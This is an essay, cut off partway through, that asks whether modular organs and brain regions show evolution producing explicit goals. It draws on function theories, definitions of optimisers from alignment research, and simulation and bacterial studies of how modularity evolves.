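# Whether modular organs and brain regions show that evolution produces explicit goals

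## The argument from organs to goals, and the terms it uses

In biology, modularity is the division of an organism into *modules*, parts whose elements interact more with one another than with the rest of the body. The heart and the liver are examples. Each has its own tissue, location and function, and humans have both instead of a single organ that pumps and cleans the blood. Areas of the brain also seem to do different things. Modularity is distinct from *specialisation*, which means that a part does one job rather than many, whatever its pattern of connections.

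People describe these parts by their purposes, saying that the heart is for pumping and the eye is for seeing. Since Darwin, biologists have been able to explain such facts without a designer, but people still talk about purposes. If evolution gives organisms parts that have purposes, perhaps it also produces organisms that contain goals, meaning something inside them that represents an outcome and steers them towards it. Philosophers of biology have argued about this since the mid-twentieth century. It also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because training a neural network is also a selection process. If selection tends to put a system's goal in a separate part, engineers might be able to find that part and change it.

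### The argument step by step

The reasoning from organs to goals has five steps:

1. Organisms consist of distinct parts, and people can understand what many of those parts do.
2. The parts do these jobs because natural selection kept them for their effects.
3. Parts that exist because of their effects have purposes, so evolution produces purposive structure.
4. A system with purposive structure holds its purposes inside it, as goals that it consults when it acts.
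5. Therefore evolution produces explicit goals.

This list is a reconstruction, and no author seems to have defended all of it, although the early steps have plenty of support. Alignment researchers who study modularity argue that biological systems are modular and that humans can understand their internals, and they expect much the same of trained neural networks. They usually reason that selection favours modular organisms when the environment's demands change piece by piece. Some also ask, without answering, whether the goals inside agents are often modules too. Their question concerns the goals of whole agents, and they do not claim that a heart or a liver pursues a goal of its own.

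Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, treats the step from purposive structure to inner goals as unresolved. He uses "selection theorem" to mean a result about what kind of internal structure selection will favour across a broad class of environments. His open problems include whether a selected agent has a goal at all, what data structure could represent one, and the question that the fourth step takes as settled: "Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like internal architecture?" Theorists have since proved a result of this type for predictions. An agent that does well on average across structured families of prediction tasks must have an internal state that predicts what its actions will lead to. The theorem is about this predictive model, which is different from a goal.

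The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the biologist Michael Levin come closest to stating the conclusion in print, in Scientific American's *New Clues about the Origins of Biological Intelligence* (2022). They write that modules "implement local goals" and give the example of the liver, which controls nutrients in the blood relatively independently of the brain. They also say modules have a basic problem-solving intelligence, but they use "intelligence" broadly, for any purposeful response to available information. They do not claim that a liver generates possible responses and scores them against a stored objective.

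They mainly want to explain how evolution can reuse a complicated module without rebuilding it. They argue that a few key elements can switch the whole module on. In one experiment they cite, researchers activated as few as two neurons in a mouse's brain and set off a visual perception that led to behaviour. In other work, a simple bioelectric pattern induced cells to build an eye on a tadpole's gut. These results show that a small signal can start a large and orderly process, but they leave open whether anything in the tissue represents the finished eye.

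### Function and purpose

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the phrase "purposive structure", which has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, an organism has purposive structure if its parts can be distinguished by function, such as moving blood or digesting food. On the strong reading, the organism contains a representation of a purpose and consults it when deciding what to do. The first three steps of the argument establish the weak reading at most, but the fourth requires the strong one.

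The word "function" is also ambiguous. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* distinguishes two senses that philosophers have developed since the 1970s. The *selected-effect* sense, which descends from Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, explains why a part exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, and this helped those animals leave descendants with hearts. The *causal-role* sense, due to Robert Cummins, explains how a larger system comes to have its capacities. A heart has a causal role in circulation if its pumping helps explain why blood circulates, regardless of where the heart came from. Unless qualified, "function" below means the selected effect.

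The two senses can give different answers about the same part. Flight helped the ostrich's ancestors survive, so it is part of the causal history of ostrich wings, but those wings no longer have the function of flight. Capraru regards cases like this as a problem for selected-effect theories, which have to explain how a part can lose its function when its history stays the same. These theories are better at explaining failure. Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs even though most never do, and a theory based only on what each sperm cell achieves could not account for this.

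A part can have a function in either sense without representing anything, which is the important point for the argument from organs. The stomach has a digestive function in the selected-effect sense if stomachs exist today because of what they contributed to digestion in the past. A stomach can have this history without containing any record of it. In the causal-role sense, a part's function is its role in how a larger system works now, and it can play that role even if nothing in the system represents anything.

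*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes how the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr sorted the apparent purposes of living things into separate categories. Mayr called organs such as the heart adapted features. He used "teleonomic" for processes with an endpoint, such as the regulation of body temperature or the migration of salmon, and he thought of the heart as an organ that carries out one such process, the circulation of the blood. He kept the term "purposive behaviour" for cases in which an animal mentally represents a goal and acts to reach it. Okasha agrees that organs are the wrong sort of thing to have goals. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

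Even when a behaviour plausibly has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lights show that the plankton follow light intensity, so Wright took constant light to be the goal of the behaviour and a steady oxygen supply to be its function. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be something like escape from predators, but he accepts that a function can be merely a correlate of a goal. If the plankton represented anything, it would be the light. Philosophers and alignment researchers often encounter this pattern in animals with brains, which represent a *proxy goal*, such as food or warmth, whose pursuit usually helped their ancestors to reproduce.

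Okasha cites psychological studies suggesting that people, from a young age, see intention and purpose where there is none. He takes seriously the possibility that embryos, immune systems and courting fireflies seem alike only because they all provoke this reaction. He thinks goal-directedness can be defended as an objective category only if its members share some feature of their mechanisms, and that the best candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint of a process and helps to produce that process. People can easily describe an organ as having a purpose, but this is therefore poor evidence that the organ has such a state.

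### What counts as an explicit optimiser

The strong reading needs a definition that does not depend on how a system strikes an observer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supply one. A system is an optimiser, on their account, if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition has two requirements, and a system can satisfy either without the other:

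- *Search*: the system generates several candidates and keeps those that score better on some test.
- *Represented goal*: an internal state stands for a desired outcome, can be changed separately from the rest of the system, and redirects behaviour when it changes.

A system that does both, and scores its candidates against the represented goal, is an *explicit optimiser*. An *implicit optimiser* reliably brings about an outcome that no part of it represents. Hubinger and colleagues would not call the second kind an optimiser, because they define an optimiser entirely by its internal structure, not by the relation between its inputs and outputs.

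They also distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what some process optimised it to do, from its "goal", which is whatever the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, because its designer did the searching, going through possible shapes until one held the water in. Similarly, training gives most image classifiers a low error rate, but they do not in general run any search of their own. Both are *optimised systems*, things that a selecting or designing process has shaped, whether or not they optimise anything themselves. In these terms, the argument from organs goes from evidence that hearts and livers are optimised systems to the claim that evolution produces explicit optimisers.

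Finding an objective that fits a system's behaviour does not show that the system has an explicit goal. Any behaviour maximises some objective, such as one that assigns a score of one to whatever the system does and zero to everything else. Even a brick maximises an objective of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues point this out to show that such "behavioural objectives" are uninformative for systems that do not optimise.

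Hubinger and colleagues' remarks on evolution are often read as support for the stronger conclusion, and they partly support it. They describe natural selection as selecting organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism's genes across its own offspring and its relatives. Most of the organisms it produces, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has already chosen. Humans, they say, also run goal-directed optimisation in their brains, a claim that depends on neuroscience and not on the layout of human organs. The contrast between plants and humans does not depend on modularity, since plants also have separate organs such as roots, leaves and flowers. Hubinger and colleagues add that the comparison with evolution would not survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an evocative analogy and, "to some extent", an existence proof. They are also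 unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, so their search-based definition of an optimiser is useful for sorting cases but may not mark the most important boundary.

### The bottle cap and the liver

The bottle cap came into this debate through Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, as a counterexample to a tempting way of defining optimisation without looking inside the system. On that definition, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missor doing something random. A bottle cap would therefore count as optimising for water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, since the cap is just a rigid object that somebody made to keep the water in.

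Filan concedes that a defender could count something as an optimiser only if that is the simplest way to describe it. This would exclude a bottle cap, which is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. He therefore offers his own liver as a harder case, because it is too complicated for a short description. If his liver stopped working, he would die and could not earn any money. It is also difficult to think of anything the liver could do, with the rest of his body unchanged, that would make him much richer. Under the outside definition, the liver is therefore an excellent optimiser of his bank balance. Filan prefers to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. Evolution explains the connection with money, because it favoured organisms that reproduce, and the abilities this required also help people to earn. He concludes that a better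 definition should look at the algorithm a system runs.

A reader of the essay proposed that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect the sensing to the acting so that some objective tends to increase. A bottle cap senses nothing, and a liver senses the blood but not its owner's bank account. The test therefore rules out money as the liver's goal, but nobody was likely to believe that livers pursue wealth. Some condition of the blood is a more serious candidate, and Filan's case does not address it.

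Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, answers Filan by changing the unit of analysis. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program reaches the same answer. Similarly, if someone knocks down a wall at night, a building crew with a blueprint will rebuild it the next day.

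The bottle cap fails this test because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. Flint declines to answer yes or no about the liver. He says that a person trying to earn money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. He compares asking whether the liver is the part that does the optimising to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He proposes to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about the whole system.

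The reply is persuasive about livers, but it supports the argument from organs less than it might seem to. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also a weak optimising system on Flint's definition, and a ball has no goal. Earlier philosophers who defined goal-directedness by behaviour had the same problem with a marble in a bowl. Ernest Nagel added a condition to exclude the marble, but Okasha judges that no version of the approach has excluded such cases while also picking out a unique goal for each process. So the fact that a whole body steers reliably towards some state does not show that it represents that state.

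Two of Flint's measures come closer to what the argument requires. *Duality* is how far the part of a system that does the optimising can be separated from the part it acts on. A robot that moves a vase has high duality, while a growing tree has almost none, even though it can keep growing after losing a branch or its whole trunk. *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny change can give the system a new target without making it less robust. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it move the vase to another shelf. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, one would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once. Retargetability is close to a practical test for a represented goal. The division of a body into heart and liver instead separates one bodily job from another, and an organism could have it in full without any boundary between its goals and the machinery that serves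 them.

### Goals and search, considered separately

A system can represent a goal, perform search, do both, or do neither. Modular parts with understandable functions are compatible with all four possibilities.

A heart valve is an implicit optimiser. The shape of its tissue makes the flaps open when blood pushes from one side and close when it pushes from the other, which reliably keeps blood moving in one direction. But the valve contains no representation of the right direction and does not search among alternatives. A household thermostat has a minimal represented goal, because turning the dial changes the temperature at which the heating comes on without changing the rest of the device. It does not search either, since it only compares two temperatures and switches the heating on or off.

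Natural selection is the clearest case of search without a represented goal. It produces variants and retains those that leave more descendants. Fowler, in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, argues that fitness has no single explicit representation anywhere in the environment, whereas a programmer can write down the loss function that a neural network learns to reduce. If Fowler is right, evolution does not meet the strict definition of an optimiser, and any explicit goals it has produced were not copied from one of its own. A planning program meets both requirements, search and a represented goal, because it compares possible plans by how well each would achieve a stored objective.

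| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| **No represented goal** | Heart valve | Natural selection |
| **Represented goal** | Thermostat | Planning program (explicit optimiser) |

Judging by behaviour alone can lead us to misclassify an animal. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, will take a detour around an obstacle even when this means losing sight of the prey. According to experiments that Okasha reports, they do this without planning, by following a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines in their field of view, which tells them which way to turn at each moment. But they also appear to scan the ground before they set off, so they look as if they are comparing routes against a goal.

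## How modular organisms are and what makes them so

The argument from organs to goals starts from the fact that organisms consist of distinct parts. Biologists can measure how distinct the parts are if they describe the system as a network, a set of *nodes* joined by *edges*. In a network of a cell's metabolism, the nodes are chemicals, and an edge joins two chemicals if a reaction turns one into the other. In a network of genes, an edge means that one gene affects the activity of another.

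### Measuring modularity

The usual measure is a score called Q. An algorithm divides the nodes into groups, and Q compares the share of edges that fall inside the groups with the share that would fall there by chance:

Q = Σ [ e/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, *e* is the number of edges inside it and *d* is the total number of connections its nodes have, while *m* is the number of edges in the whole network. The second term is the chance level. Every edge has two ends, so the network has 2*m* ends, and *d* of them belong to the group's nodes. An edge drawn at random therefore has both ends in the group with a probability of about (*d*/2*m*)².

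For example, two triangles joined by a single edge form a network with 7 edges and therefore 14 edge ends. Each triangle contains 3 edges, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 connections, for a total of 7. Treating each triangle as a group gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Other divisions give a lower Q. It is about 0.08 if the two nodes on the joining edge form one group and the other two nodes of each triangle form their own group, and zero if all six nodes are in one group. A network's score is the highest Q that any division gives.

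A score of 0.36 means little until we know what a random network would get, because the algorithm can find a division with a positive score in almost any network. There are 54 ways to wire the six nodes so that each keeps its own number of connections. The best score averages about 0.185 across them, and six of the 54 wirings are pairs of joined triangles again. Researchers therefore often normalise the score. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, use this version:

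Qₘ = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average score of randomised networks, and Q_max is the highest possible score, estimated as 1 − 1/M for a network with M modules. With two modules this is 0.5, so the joined triangles get (0.357 − 0.185)/(0.5 − 0.185), or about 0.55.

Normalising a modularity score can change whether a network counts as modular. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) show a simulated gene network with a raw score of 0.18 and a normalised score of −0.1, so it is less modular than a typical random network. Another of their networks has a raw score of 0.39 and a normalised score of 0.7. In *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, Takemoto (2013) reports that real metabolic networks have raw scores of around 0.8, but notes that some researchers doubt whether they are significantly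 more modular than expected by chance.

A deeper limitation is that Q counts connections and ignores what passes along them. If two connections between a pair of modules cancel each other out, Q still counts both. Some researchers would prefer a measure based on information, but two parts that receive the same input will carry much of the same information even if neither affects the other. Takemoto adds that in metabolism, the groups an algorithm finds from the wiring often do not match the groups biologists recognise by function.

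### How separate organs are

Hearts and livers are easy to tell apart without a modularity score. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a 2024 review, calls eyes, hearts and livers modules because evolution has reused them with little change across whole classes of animals, such as mammals. However, organs correspond to functions less closely than the example of the heart suggests.

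Many organs have several jobs. The pancreas releases digestive enzymes into the gut and hormones such as insulin into the blood. The kidneys filter the blood, help control blood pressure, convert vitamin D into its active form and produce the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The liver stores sugar, breaks down toxins, makes proteins and aids digestion. Different cells do the pancreas's two jobs, with the hormone-producing cells sitting in small clusters among the others, whereas a single type of cell does most of the liver's jobs.

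Many jobs also need several organs. The parathyroid glands, bones, kidneys and gut all help keep blood calcium steady. Immune defence depends on the bone marrow, thymus, spleen and lymph nodes, and on cells that patrol nearly every tissue. Whether an organ is a module therefore depends on which interactions we count. Liver cells mainly touch other liver cells, but they exchange chemicals with the whole body through the blood.

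Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether organs are an example of modularity. A critic of the usual view argued that they show specialisation. He said a body with 200,000 cells will do better if half are built for pumping blood and half for digesting food than if all are built to do both. This would explain why there are two kinds of cell, but not why the cells of each kind sit together, which he attributed to logistics. Digestive cells have to be near the food, muscle cells have to line up so that their forces add, and cells that process information together have to be close because signals travel slowly. If materials, forces and signals could jump instantly between any two points in the body, he would not necessarily expect it to have organs in the normal sense.

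The researchers studying why modularity evolves thought that specialisation needed explaining too. Small neural networks often perform well with nearly everything connected to everything else, so it is not obvious why cells could not do several jobs at once. The critic replied that a cell is like a tank in a chemical plant. An engineer making eleven chemicals in one well-mixed tank must make them all at the same acidity and salinity, and will get worse results than an engineer with several tanks. His example was the stomach cells that secrete acid, which need a steady concentration of potassium, whereas in a neuron, he said, the concentration drops sharply whenever the cell fires. The researchers wondered whether evolution could have built a signalling cell on some other chemistry. He answered that any alternative would have drawbacks of its own.

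The potassium example is weaker than it looks. When a neuron fires, its voltage swings, but so few ions cross the membrane that the concentration inside barely changes. Cells can also keep different conditions in separate internal compartments, and one type of cell can do many chemical jobs, as liver cells do. Still, different jobs can place conflicting demands on a cell. For example, a cell shaped to contract can hardly also be shaped to carry signals over a metre. These conflicts explain why cells specialise, while the disadvantages of distance explain why they cluster. Neither explanation requires the organism to represent a goal, because specialised cells make a body work better whether or not anything inside it represents pumping or digestion.

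### Why modularity needs an explanation

Modular systems are easier to build and repair. In a parable from 1962, the economist Herbert Simon compared two watchmakers whose watches each had about 1,000 parts. One put his watches together piece by piece, and an unfinished watch fell apart whenever he stopped to answer the phone. The other built stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he lost only a little work when interrupted. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) use the parable to introduce their review, *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*. Evolution can similarly improve a modular organism one part at a time, without losing what already works in the others.

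But these advantages do not guarantee that modularity will evolve. Lorenz and colleagues note that modular designs are a tiny fraction of all possible designs, and that the best design for a given task is often not modular. They also cite Welch and Waxman, who studied a standard mathematical model in which organisms with more traits adapt more slowly. Restricting each mutation to the traits of one module did not remove this disadvantage. Modularity sped up adaptation when a single trait was badly adapted, but could slow it when all traits were.

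An organism also gains nothing today from being able to adapt quickly to some future environment, so selection for adaptability may be too weak to produce much modularity. Biologists have proposed several causes that might act sooner but have not agreed on which matters most.

### Demands that change piece by piece

The best-known hypothesis is called *modularly varying goals*. An animal's surroundings may become colder while its food stays the same, or the reverse. If separate parts handle temperature and digestion, selection can alter one without damaging the other. "Goal" here means a demand that the environment places on an organism, or a rule that a researcher uses to score a simulated one.

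Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested the idea in 2005 by evolving logic circuits and small neural networks on a computer. The neural networks received input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side counted as objects. Each generation consisted of randomly altered copies of the most successful networks from the one before. Every few generations, the researchers switched the task between detecting whether both sides had an object and detecting whether at least one side did.

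With a fixed rule, the networks did not become modular, and Lorenz and colleagues report that systems that started out modular soon lost their modules. Under the alternating rules, the networks evolved one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two results. When the rule changed, only the final part had to change. Changing the task at random did not produce modules, so the successive tasks had to share components.

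Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reduced the process to a model that they could solve exactly. An organism is a matrix A, a table of numbers that turns inputs V into outputs AV. Its fitness is highest when the outputs match the required outputs U and the numbers in the table are small:

F = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

The term with ε penalizes large entries, and the last term penalizes wrong outputs. A case with two inputs and two outputs shows why alternation matters. Suppose the input (1, 1) must produce the output (1, 1). When ε is small, the total penalty is lowest if all four entries are close to ½, so that each output draws equally on both inputs. The squares of the entries then add up to about 1. Now suppose the requirement changes, and the input (1, −1) must produce (1, −1). The old matrix gives (0, 0),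 so both outputs are wrong. The only matrix that meets both requirements exactly connects the first output only to the first input and the second output only to the second input. It is perfectly modular, but the squares of its entries add up to 2. Under either requirement alone, selection would therefore replace it with a less modular matrix that has a lower penalty. If the requirements keep alternating, the modular matrix has the advantage that it needs no rewiring.

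The experimental evidence is mixed. A group of alignment researchers tried to repeat the retina experiment, and their networks stayed non-modular under both alternating and fixed rules. They tried different mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. They did not repeat the logic-circuit experiment, and they chose parents for each generation in a simpler way than Kashtan and Alon did, so they described the replication as having mostly failed. They also argued that an effect general enough to explain modularity in biology should survive such small changes.

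They suspect that repeated switching between the same two rules may favour a network that has no modules but copes well with that particular switch. To test this, they proposed drawing from a large set of rules with shared components and never using the same rule twice. Although they found no effect on the retina task, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did obtain modular networks on it by alternating rules. The effect was weak when the rules changed too slowly.

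Variation in space may also promote modularity. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, a 2009 study, simulated logic circuits evolving in an environment that varied from place to place. Without local extinctions, the circuits became highly efficient but not modular. When extinctions emptied some places, modular circuits emerged, apparently because they could adapt quickly to the vacant places.

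None of these simulated organisms has to represent the demand it meets. In the retina experiment, the researcher's program contains the rule and uses it to score the networks. Each network is scored under a single rule and receives no signal about which rule it is. The wiring changes across generations because networks that score higher leave more copies. The experiment therefore produces modules that correspond to parts of the "goal" in the researcher's sense, but nothing that represents a goal in the sense the argument from organs depends on.

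### Bacteria in changing and constant habitats

If changing demands produce modularity, organisms from variable habitats should be more modular than organisms from constant ones. Parter and colleagues tested this on the metabolic networks of 117 species of bacteria. They sorted the species into six classes, from those that live only in or on a host, where conditions are most constant, to those that live in soil. Modularity rose with the variability of the habitat, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was still 0.59 when they shrank all the networks to 60 nodes, but it fell to 0.24 when they removed the effect of network size statistically. Some classes were also small, with only four aquatic species and three from soil.

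They also compared two related bacteria. *E. coli* moves between the guts of mammals and the outside world, while *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. In *E. coli*, separate pathways make histidine (an amino acid) and purines (building blocks of DNA), and both produce the same intermediate chemical. Keeping the pathways separate lets the bacterium shut one down when its product is available from outside. *Buchnera* always has to make histidine, so its purine pathway can always get the intermediate from the histidine pathway. *Buchnera* has partly merged the two pathways and needs fewer enzymes, as the theory predicts for an organism whose demands stop varying.

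The broader correlation between habitat and modularity disappeared when Takemoto repeated the analysis on 115 of the species, using a later database that contained many more known reactions. The networks had grown by an average of 59 per cent in chemicals and 69 per cent in connections, and the correlation was now −0.03. It was 0.31 when he used the older database, so his methods probably did not cause the difference. Additions to the database had lowered modularity most in species from variable habitats. He did find that modularity was slightly lower in bacteria that need oxygen and in those that live at very high temperatures.

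Takemoto leaves open whether habitat has an effect, and he thinks the six classes may be too crude to capture how variable a habitat is. Even a reliable correlation would not show which came first. Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, point out that bacteria with modular metabolism may be better at colonising new places, so modularity could lead to a varied habitat instead of resulting from one. Either way, the bacterium needs only enzymes and the genes that regulate them. A cell can stop making histidine when histidine is plentiful without representing any goal that this serves.

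### The cost of connections

Another explanation for modularity doesn't require a changing environment. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Selection should therefore remove connections that contribute little, and a network with few, short connections is more likely to form clusters. Neuroscientists have suggested since the nineteenth century that modularity might be a by-product of limiting connections in this way.

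Clune and colleagues tested this on the eight-pixel retina, using the rule that required objects on both sides. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations and scored each network on all 256 possible patterns. In one set of 50 trials they selected for performance alone. In another 50 they also selected for low connection costs, measured by the squared lengths of all connections. They took cost into account only 25 per cent of the time, to make it less important than performance. For the last two rows of the table below, they ran further trials until they had 50 perfectly performing networks of each kind and then changed the rule.

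| | Performance alone | Performance and connection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with nodes that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

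Surprisingly, the networks penalised for their connections also performed better. Clune and colleagues explain this by mapping the best networks they could find at each combination of connection penalty and modularity. Networks that performed perfectly existed all over the map, including many with high penalties and low modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were highly modular. The penalty pushed populations towards this region, where networks had fewer connections to get right.

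Further experiments ruled out several other explanations. Replacing the connection cost with a random number as the second objective did not have the same effect. Mutations that deleted connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modular networks either. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave results similar to the original ones. So did shuffling the positions of the inputs, which shows that the modules did not depend on the left pixels being next to one another.

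Part of the rise in Q from 0.18 to 0.42 may come from the smaller number of connections in networks evolved with a penalty for connections. Clune and colleagues found that networks that would incur a low penalty tend to be more modular even when they are generated at random and perform no task. They also found higher modularity with the penalty on a task that has no natural division, detecting whether any four pixels were on. Better evidence that the modules matched the task is that the left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in more than half of the trials with the penalty and in none of the trials without it.

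How far this explains real organisms depends on how large their connection costs are. Clune and colleagues say that the evidence for direct selection against connection costs is strongest for blood vessels and nervous systems. For genes and metabolism, they can only suggest possible costs, such as the limited space near a gene for the proteins that regulate it. It is less clear that each extra connection adds much cost in bacteria, where signalling molecules diffuse through the cell. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, connection costs and changing demands together produced more modularity than either did alone.

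Reducing wiring in this way does not require a represented goal. An organism with less wiring has more energy left over, and its offspring inherit the sparser wiring. In the retina experiment, even the modules that solve each half of the task perfectly respond in fixed ways to patterns of pixels.

### One network with several states

Changing demands may also be a poor explanation for modularity in parts of the body that evolution has kept stable. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner give the example of the genes that divide an insect embryo into segments, which form a robust module that does similar work across many groups of insects. It seems unlikely that fluctuating demands on a fly's segments keep this module separate. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner propose that modularity arises when the same network of genes has to settle into different states in different parts of the body.

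In their model, each gene is on or off, and other genes push it towards one state or the other. The network updates step by step until it reaches a stable pattern. They first selected populations of networks for reaching one pattern. After 500 generations, they began selecting for also reaching a second pattern from a different starting point. The two patterns differed in five of the ten genes.

Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and in a longer run it stayed at the new level for at least 10,000 generations. The genes that had to keep the same state tended to end up in one module, and those that had to switch in another. A switching gene that influences a constant one may disturb it, and a constant gene that influences a switching one may keep it from switching, so selection removes connections between the two groups. When the two patterns differed in every gene, modularity did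 not increase, although the networks still evolved to produce both. Adding a third pattern, which divided the genes into smaller groups, increased modularity further.

Later models show that whether modularity increases depends on the details of the model. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks*, Espinosa-Soto (2018) found that modularity rises more when networks have few connections, or when random disturbances alter their starting states. Disturbances expose harmful connections that would otherwise stay hidden. By contrast, *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) found no increase in modularity in a model of hosts and parasites, even when only half of the genes were involved. One difference is that the target patterns in this model alternated over time, whereas Espinosa-Soto and Wagner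 required networks to produce both patterns in the same period.

A gene network of this kind has something like a goal, since it returns to the same stable pattern from various starting points. But the network contains no separate description of that pattern. The researchers' program stores the target patterns for scoring. Evolution therefore has to change the network's connections to make it settle into a different pattern.

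### Duplication, mutation and drift

Modularity might also arise without being useful. When an organism copies its DNA, it sometimes duplicates a gene, and the copy initially interacts with the same partners as the original. As genes are repeatedly duplicated and the copies gradually diverge, they can form clusters of related genes and proteins. Lorenz and colleagues describe artificial networks, grown by duplication, whose modular structure resembles that of yeast protein interactions. Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde argued in 2008 that cellular networks can become modular without changing goals to select for it.

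Allan Force and colleagues proposed a related process for the control of genes. Suppose that one stretch of DNA switches a gene on in both the jaw and the limbs. Mutations may gradually replace it with two stretches, one for each place. The animal's body stays the same, so selection neither favours nor opposes the change, which can spread by *genetic drift*, the random rise and fall of gene variants in a population. If the environment later favours a different jaw, evolution can change the jaw without affecting the limbs, but the separation did not arise because of this advantage.

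The way mutations work may also affect modularity. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, a conference abstract, compares two kinds of mutation in a model where particular groups of inputs affect particular groups of outputs. When mutations multiply the strength of a connection by a random number, connections near zero stay there, and modular structure appears. When mutations add a random number, weak connections soon become strong again, and no modular structure forms. The abstract argues that multiplication describes biological mutations better.

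Lorenz and colleagues raise two objections to explanations that rely on chance. The first is that most of the proteins that switch genes on and off in *E. coli* came from other bacteria rather than from duplication. The second is that chance might explain how modules first appear, but not why they last if non-modular designs perform better. In one model they describe, the need to respond to two signals produced modular pathways, which then drifted back towards non-modular ones that worked equally well. The first objection limits how much duplication can explain in bacteria, but it applies less to animal organs. The second suggests that modules need something like connection costs, as well as chance, to last. Duplication and drift depend even less on an organism having goals than the other causes do, since they can produce modules that are not yet useful.

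### Parts that only look designed for a purpose

In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against assuming that every feature of an organism exists for a purpose. Their example was St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel, wherever two of the arches meet. Artists later filled the spandrels in St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold them.

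Biologists now use "spandrel" for a feature that arose as a by-product of something else. The human chin, one of Gould and Lewontin's examples, may result from two regions of the jaw growing at different rates, even though it looks like a distinct part with its own function. The sound of a heartbeat is also a by-product, even though doctors find it useful.

Modularity itself may be partly a spandrel. Clune and colleagues say it is tempting to describe modularity that results from connection costs this way, because selection to reduce those costs produces modules as a by-product. They add that these modules can then help a population adapt, so selection may later strengthen them. The modules would then acquire a function they did not have at first.

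A part's function and its separateness can therefore have different origins. Natural selection kept livers because of what they do to the blood, so a liver has functions in the selected-effect sense. That doesn't show that selection kept livers separate from other organs because separation was useful. The liver's cells may sit together because spreading them out would use more resources, or because of how the embryo grows. Either way, the organ's boundary would look as purposeful as if separation itself had been useful.

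## Organs that keep a quantity steady or search for a solution

Knowing why an organ is separate from its neighbours does not tell us how it works inside. Many organs keep a quantity such as temperature or blood sugar within narrow limits. This looks like better evidence of inner goals than separateness, because a system that holds a quantity steady behaves as if it were aiming at a value. Whether the system stores that value depends on its mechanism, including what it senses, what it compares, and what acts on the result.

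### Body temperature, with one thermostat or several

The temperature deep in the human body usually stays within a few tenths of a degree. The 2020 review *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* still presents the older explanation, that the brain contains a thermostat. In this account, sensors in the skin and the body's core send signals about local temperature to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. A network of neurons averages these signals, compares the result with a *set point* (a stored reference value) of about 37 °C, and triggers heat production or heat loss. If this is right, the body contains a minimal represented goal, as a household thermostat does.

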